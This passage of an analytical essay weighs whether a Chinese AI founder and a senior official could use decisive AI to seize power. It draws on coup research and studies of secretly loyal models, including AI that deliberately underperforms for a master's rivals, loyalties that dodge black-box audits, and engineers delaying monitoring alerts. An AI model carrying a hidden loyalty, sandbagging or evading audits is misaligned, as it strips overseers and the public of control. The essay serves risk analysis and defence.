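State investment is widespread, so many officials have a reason to want these companies to do well. The pension fund, Shenzhen and Yangzhou would all stand to lose if regulators threatened Moonshot, and some of them might ask for leniency. That would help against a minor regulator, but similar backing didn't save Ant's listing. Shared investments also don't make these officials a faction, because they may not know each other or want the same person in power.

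Founder control makes it hard for a patron to take over a company by buying shares. At DeepSeek, even someone who secretly owned every share in both investor partnerships wouldn't have a vote. But founder control also means a patron needs to win over only one person. If DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed to help, he wouldn't have to persuade outside shareholders, and few people would need to know.

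Money would probably not persuade Liang. A Chinese rich list put his fortune at 280 billion yuan in October 2026, according to 郑, which is more than 400 times what Sun Lijun took in bribes over 19 years. Chips, electricity or protection from arrest might tempt Liang more, and only officials can provide that protection.

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups while competing with them. Alibaba has invested in three. Someone with leverage over Tencent's leaders might learn a good deal about the whole industry, but couldn't use Tencent to direct the start-ups, because it has no votes at DeepSeek and only minority stakes in the other four.

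A patron who won over one founder would have one of at least nine developers, counting the four big technology companies. For now, he would gain a skilled team and, unless the company's model was already free to download, perhaps a few months' lead.

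## How decisive AI could change the bargain between a company and a faction

Suppose a Chinese company built decisive AI, and its founder and a senior official considered using it together in a struggle for power. No company has such AI, and no such alliance is publicly known.

Businessmen and companies gave Bo Xilai, Zhou Yongkang and Ma Jian money, property and contracts, but each official still needed many people to act for him. Any of those people could turn on him, as Wang Lijun turned on Bo by fleeing to the American consulate. If AI did their work, fewer people would be in a position to betray an official.

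### Why taking power requires other people

Regime insiders overthrow dictators more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body, hereditary successions and cases where the manner of exit was unclear. Regime insiders removed 205 of these leaders, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

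Svolik calls all 205 of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. They include the one in 1964, when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev. A struggle inside the Chinese Party might look more like that than like a military takeover. The two-thirds figure is the share of ousted dictators who were removed by insiders, not the chance that a given dictator will lose power to them.

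The figure probably overstates the danger to Xi Jinping. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have monopolised power. Established autocrats usually leave office in other ways. Joseph Stalin died after a stroke, and a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein. Svolik thinks formal rules restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. His data stop before Xi took power, but after the recent purges Xi looks much more like Mao than Hu, which again points to his succession as the dangerous time.

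Most insiders have to decide whom to support without knowing what the others will do. Singh's *Seizing power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and treats them as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects everyone else to choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people caught up in a coup find it hard to tell whether it is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer who dislikes the plotters may therefore support them because he thinks they are about to win.

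According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Singh sees coups as coordination games and rejects the more familiar views of them as battles or violent elections. The stronger force should usually win a battle, and the more popular side should usually win an election. But a small and unpopular group can win a coordination game if everyone believes that it has already won.

In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of a coup by a tenth of an army. It might succeed even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old leader, because they couldn't safely ask each other what they thought. They would see no one resisting and conclude that resistance was hopeless.

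A plot needs a few people to act and many others to do nothing. Those who act know about the plot beforehand, so any of them could expose it. Decisive AI could reduce the number of people who have to act, and it could also influence what everyone else expects to happen.

### Three ways AI could replace allies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors. It is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The researchers think such AI could help someone seize power in a democracy or an autocracy, although they designed their countermeasures for democracies.

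One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, meaning that its developers have trained it to put the leader's instructions above the law and everyone else's orders. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. If AI systems did their jobs, he wouldn't need their consent. Forethought worries most about armies in which robots have fully replaced human soldiers.

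In China, the top leader could demand AI that follows his personal orders more easily than anyone else could, since he already commands the army. A vice-minister would have to explain to his superiors why the ministry's software followed his personal orders.

A secret loyalty avoids that awkward conversation. The AI appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually serves somebody else. Forethought thinks that the executives of AI companies are the people most likely to introduce one. In 2025, introducing one would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might have talked, but companies that automate their research will have fewer such people. One generation of secretly loyal systems could also help to build the next. The centre might then unknowingly buy a system that served a minister or the company's founder.

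The remaining factor is exclusive access, when only a few people can use a powerful AI. Forethought expects access to narrow as costs rise and fewer companies can compete. Companies may also restrict their most dangerous systems to a handful of senior people. Even if the government never installed the AI, a group with exclusive access could get much better advice about political strategy than its rivals, or become much better at hacking.

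These factors can reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could give it a secret loyalty that inspectors with weaker AI would miss. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately underperform for its master's rivals, which would give him exclusive access to its full abilities even if everyone had bought the same product.

A founder and an official could each supply something the other lacks. The founder controls the AI and how his company trains it, while the official may be able to get a ministry to use it or keep investigators away from the company. Bo's friend Xu Ming, by contrast, supplied money that Bo could have got from another tycoon.

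*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 percentage points of this. They are fairly unlikely mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. An official who protected the company might run the office responsible for noticing this, which could make that protection very valuable.

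The forecast assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. It also relies heavily on gut estimates, as nonplus says, and covers the whole world rather than one country's leadership. The obstacle it identifies is more useful here than its percentages.

### Could inspectors find a secret loyalty?

Researchers have begun to study this question by deliberately giving models a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes such models at three sizes. The researchers audited them with black-box techniques, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Auditors detected more when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but they still missed most cases. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples the researchers had tampered with.

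Banerjee (2026) is fairly optimistic in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, arguing that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. This is compatible with the less optimistic view if defenders can protect and inspect the training data rather than only question the finished model.

The Chinese authorities have a legal right to inspect training data, which should help them, but how much it helps depends on how independent the inspectors are. Ma Jian got bidders to abandon a deal by citing national security. An official of his rank might use the same excuse to keep inspectors away from a company's data, or might choose the inspectors himself.

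A model might also refuse to help. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much AI models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking and in which language. It notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately. Rules like these could stop a customer from misusing a model, but they protect much less against the founder, because his company trains the model and decides what it will refuse.

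### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters so much. Its numbers are invented for illustration, except one that is loosely based on the history of coups.

Suppose that a plot has n participants, and that each has a probability p of exposing it, by talking, making a mistake or going to the authorities. If these risks are independent, the probability that the plot stays secret is:

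(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot of 40 people stays secret about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰), compared with about 77 per cent for a plot of five (0.95⁵).

Secrecy isn't enough, since Singh finds that about half of coups fail. Multiplying by one half gives the probability of success, q:

q = ½ × (1 − p)ⁿ

| Participants | Risk of exposure by each | Plot stays secret | Plot succeeds |
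|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 39% |
| 5, with the centre using its own AI to look for plots | 30% | 17% | 8% |

Now consider the founder's choice. Let victory be worth 3 to him and failure −10, because failure probably means prison or death. If he stays out, he keeps whatever his present position is worth, v. He gains by joining if:

3q − 10(1 − q) > v

Rearranging gives the lowest probability of success that he would accept:

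q > (v + 10) ÷ 13

A founder who is rich and secure under the centre might value his position at 1. He would need about an 85 per cent chance of success (11 ÷ 13) to join, so he would refuse both the large plot and the small one. He would refuse the small one even if AI guaranteed success whenever the plot stayed secret, because a plot of five people would still be exposed 23 per cent of the time.

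A founder who expects to lose his company and go to prison might value his position at −8. He would then join any plot with a chance of success above about 15 per cent (2 ÷ 13). With these numbers, he would accept a plot of up to 22 people, so he would join one of five but not one of 40.

If decisive AI let five people do the work of 40, it could therefore make a plot attractive without making victory likely. Even then, only the desperate founder would join, so in this model the centre's treatment of a founder matters as much as what his AI can do.

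### What the calculation leaves out

In practice, the risks of different participants exposing a plot aren't independent, because a single arrest can frighten several others into confessing, as investigators found with Guo Wengui's employees. The risk also grows with time. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot each month, five people would keep it secret for six months only about 21 per cent of the time. Their probability of success would be about 11 per cent, too low even for the desperate founder.

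The founder could also report the official and hope for a reward, though he might then have to explain why the official had trusted him. Or he could leave the country, as Guo did. If a founder facing ruin valued exile at −4, he would join a plot only if its chance of success were at least about 46 per cent, and the small plot's chance is only 39 per cent. By this reasoning, stopping a frightened founder from travelling could make him more likely to join a plot.

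The model leaves out the official's own calculation, as well as conscience, patriotism and the possibility that a frightened person misjudges his chances. A founder who wrongly believes he is about to be arrested would behave the same way as one who is.

Finally, five may be too few. However good the AI's advice is, someone still has to command armed people to make arrests, unless robots have replaced them. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but a human faction would face some of the same difficulties. An official with troops or police would need less help from the AI than one without them.

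### What if the centre gets the AI first?

One objection is that the centre wouldn't leave decisive AI in a founder's hands. It could demand access, put its own people in the company or take the company over, and then use the AI to look for disloyal officials. In the last row of the table, the centre's monitoring raises each person's risk of exposure to 30 per cent. The small plot would then succeed only 8 per cent of the time, and even the desperate founder would refuse. A risk above about 21 per cent per person would deter him.

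China has already used software to watch its own officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Xi has more power over officials now, and a future system might be harder for them to resist.

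In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to root out officials who leak or refuse to cooperate. This would strengthen whoever controlled the surveillance, and the centre might not control it. Officials who leak are also the most likely to expose a plot. If the patron ran the surveillance, he could find them first, and the risk of exposure might fall below 5 per cent.

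The monitoring would also make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely problem is false alarms. Suppose there are five plotters among 100,000 officials and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 innocent suspects to be confident of finding the few plotters on their list. They could set the software to flag fewer people, but it would then miss more plotters.

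Someone must also act on the warning. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides, no matter how much the ruler can see.

A more basic difficulty is that the ruler would depend on the engineers who run his AI. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes abandoned an emperor for his rival. Because the engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to check, they could make a deal with a challenger and delay the AI's warnings to him, and he might mistake the delay for an ordinary fault.

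Svolik describes the same problem with soldiers. An army strong enough to suppress a regime's opponents is also strong enough to act against the regime. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) extends his account to AI, which makes a state more capable but also makes its leader dependent on the companies that provide the technology.

The centre could reduce its dependence on a company by taking over its staff and computers. The engineers would then work for a ministry or a Party body, and a faction would need to win over the head of that body instead. This would not necessarily solve the problem, since Ma Jian and Sun Lijun both worked inside the state's own security bodies.

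Still, the objection is largely right that the top leader would benefit most. He has the best claim to any AI that a Chinese company builds, and the most power to enforce that claim. Most of the risk in nonplus's forecast also involves a head of government. Decisive AI seems more likely to make Xi or his successor impossible to remove than to help a faction remove him. A faction's opportunity would come before the central leadership knew what the company had, or during a succession, when nobody could be sure who was in charge.

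### Would rival companies cancel the advantage?

If one company helped a faction, other officials could turn to its competitors, whose models are nearly as good. For now, this is a strong reason to doubt that any single company could decide a struggle for power.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of each other, but argues that a lead that size could come to matter much more. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, progress could become very fast. If research went ten times faster, for example, a company three months ahead would be ahead by 30 months of progress at the old pace. Its rivals would speed up too, but the struggle might be over by then.

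How likely this is depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows yet. A chip shortage or staff departures could also shrink the lead. Since China's best models trail America's, an American company would probably build decisive AI first, which would give the Chinese leadership some warning of what its own companies were about to build.

Published models also make factions more equal, because every faction can download them. But a company can stop publishing, and would have an obvious reason to if its model were worth far more in private. Companies already use new models internally for months before release, according to Forethought, and in April 2025 no rule required them to disclose what those models could do.

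Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use themselves. She is thinking of American companies, but a similar rule could help the centre in China. It would make a hidden lead illegal, and competitors would have a commercial interest in reporting violations. It would also spread powerful AI more widely, which could create other dangers. An official would still have to enforce it, perhaps against a company that his own superior protected.

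### Who could switch it off?

Even a company with decisive AI would need electricity and scarce chips. Running a very large number of copies of the AI takes big data centres, which are easy to find and hard to move. State companies control the electricity grid, so the central leadership could cut off a disloyal company's power and quickly end its usefulness to a faction.

This objection seems the hardest to answer for a company that acts alone. It is less convincing for a company with a patron, because one person has to give the order and another has to carry it out. If the patron were the Party secretary of the province where the data centre stood, the local grid managers might receive contradictory orders and have to guess which side would win, as officers do in Singh's account of coups.

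A short struggle might also need less computing power than people imagine. Training a new model takes a huge amount, but a company that already serves millions of customers could switch some of its computers to other work. Mao's allies were arrested in 1976, 27 days after his death. In a struggle that short, a company could use its existing data centres, and anyone trying to detect this would have to notice that they were doing unusual work.

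Dictators have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers doing the same with computing and argues that division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. In China, that would mean keeping the data centres, the electricity supply and the right to inspect the models under officials with different patrons, and the central leadership would have to know who those patrons were.

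### Why the partners couldn't trust each other

If the plot succeeded, nobody above the founder and his patron could hold them to their bargain. Svolik argues that dictatorships lack any independent authority that can enforce agreements among the people at the top, and that violence is always possible. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides might want a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it later.

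The founder would have the most to fear at first. His patron needs him only until the struggle is over. By then the patron commands the police and perhaps the army, and knows better than anyone how dangerous the company is. He could put his own people in charge of the company, arrest the founder and present the arrest as an anti-corruption case.

The founder could protect himself by making sure the AI kept obeying him. But then, even after taking power, the patron would depend on a businessman who could turn the AI against him. The patron would also find it hard to check what the founder had done. He could bring in his own engineer, but that would add another person who might expose the plot.

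Even if the founder and the patron could each expose the other, as Ma Jian and Guo could, that wouldn't solve this problem, because the threat works only while there is a third party to inform. After a successful seizure of power, the patron would control the investigators, so the founder's secrets about him would provide very little leverage.

A founder's skills might protect him, but only while the new ruler needed people to maintain and improve the AI, and that need would shrink as the AI got better. Gunitsky points out that Russia treated its technology workers generously after many fled the country in 2022, giving them deferments from conscription and subsidising their mortgages. But Forethought warns that a ruler with advanced enough AI could replace even his closest allies.

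The illustrative calculation can include the risk of betrayal. Suppose the founder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his patron will turn on him after they win, and that betrayal would be as bad for him as failure. Victory would then be worth −3.5 on average rather than 3. The founder who faces ruin would need about a 31 per cent chance of success instead of 15. The small plot, with its 39 per cent chance of success, would still be worth joining, and he would refuse only if he thought the chance of betrayal was above about 60 per cent. The secure founder wouldn't join even if the plot were certain to succeed.

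The commitment problem is therefore a much stronger barrier to a partnership between comfortable people than to one between desperate people. The centre can also exploit the problem if it can credibly promise to spare whichever partner confesses, because each then has a reason to confess before the other does. But officials and founders who have watched the purges might not believe that promise either.

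### Wagner and the founder with nothing left to lose

Most Chinese AI founders seem to have little interest in factional politics, and they have good reasons to stay out of it. They are already rich, few have Party careers, and they have seen what happened to Jack Ma.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the owner of a private company in Russia, turned on his government in 2023, although he had been close to power. He had founded the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that fought alongside the Russian army in Ukraine. He owed his fortune to President Vladimir Putin, according to Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group's Aborted Run on Moscow* (2023). On 24 June his men advanced to within 200 kilometres of Moscow and then turned back.

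Prigozhin had been about to lose his company's independence. GZERO Media's *Russia's aborted coup, explained* reports that the Defence Ministry had ordered all such forces to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have absorbed them into the regular military. Prigozhin refused, and Putin publicly backed the ministry. The article calls Prigozhin's political position before the mutiny "increasingly untenable". The value of staying out was therefore falling quickly for him.

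CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the affair was a mutiny rather than a coup, and that Prigozhin wanted better terms from Putin and the ministry. An AI company might become dangerous in a similar way. Its founder could threaten to help a faction, or to withhold his AI from the centre, to bargain for his company's survival. He could start a crisis even if he had no plan to bring down the government.

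The response to the mutiny partly fits Singh's theory. Wagner took Rostov-on-Don, a large southern city, without firing a shot, according to The Conversation. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that Russian security officers did not want to fight the mercenaries. Many armed people apparently did nothing, as a successful coup requires. But no senior commander is known to have publicly backed Prigozhin, so nobody had much reason to expect him to win.

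The mutiny ended in less than 24 hours. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal in which Putin promised to drop criminal charges and let Prigozhin move there. David Sharp, an Israeli military expert, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that such settlements have been quite common during coups in Africa, and that talks begin when one side sees no point in going on.

Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The Kremlin denied any involvement, but many observers suspected it was responsible. If they were right, his death shows that a ruler's promise offers little protection once the other side has sent its soldiers home.

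Prigozhin had thousands of armed men, but an AI founder would have none unless the state had already given his systems control of weapons, so he would need a patron with forces of his own. However, while everyone could see Wagner's column coming, officials might not realise that a company's AI was helping one of them until the struggle was nearly over.

The order to sign contracts also gave Prigozhin a few weeks in which he still had his army but knew he was about to lose it. The centre could create a similar period by announcing the takeover of an AI company in advance. A founder who had felt secure the week before would then have a deadline, working computers and a reason to listen to an official who offered to stop the takeover.
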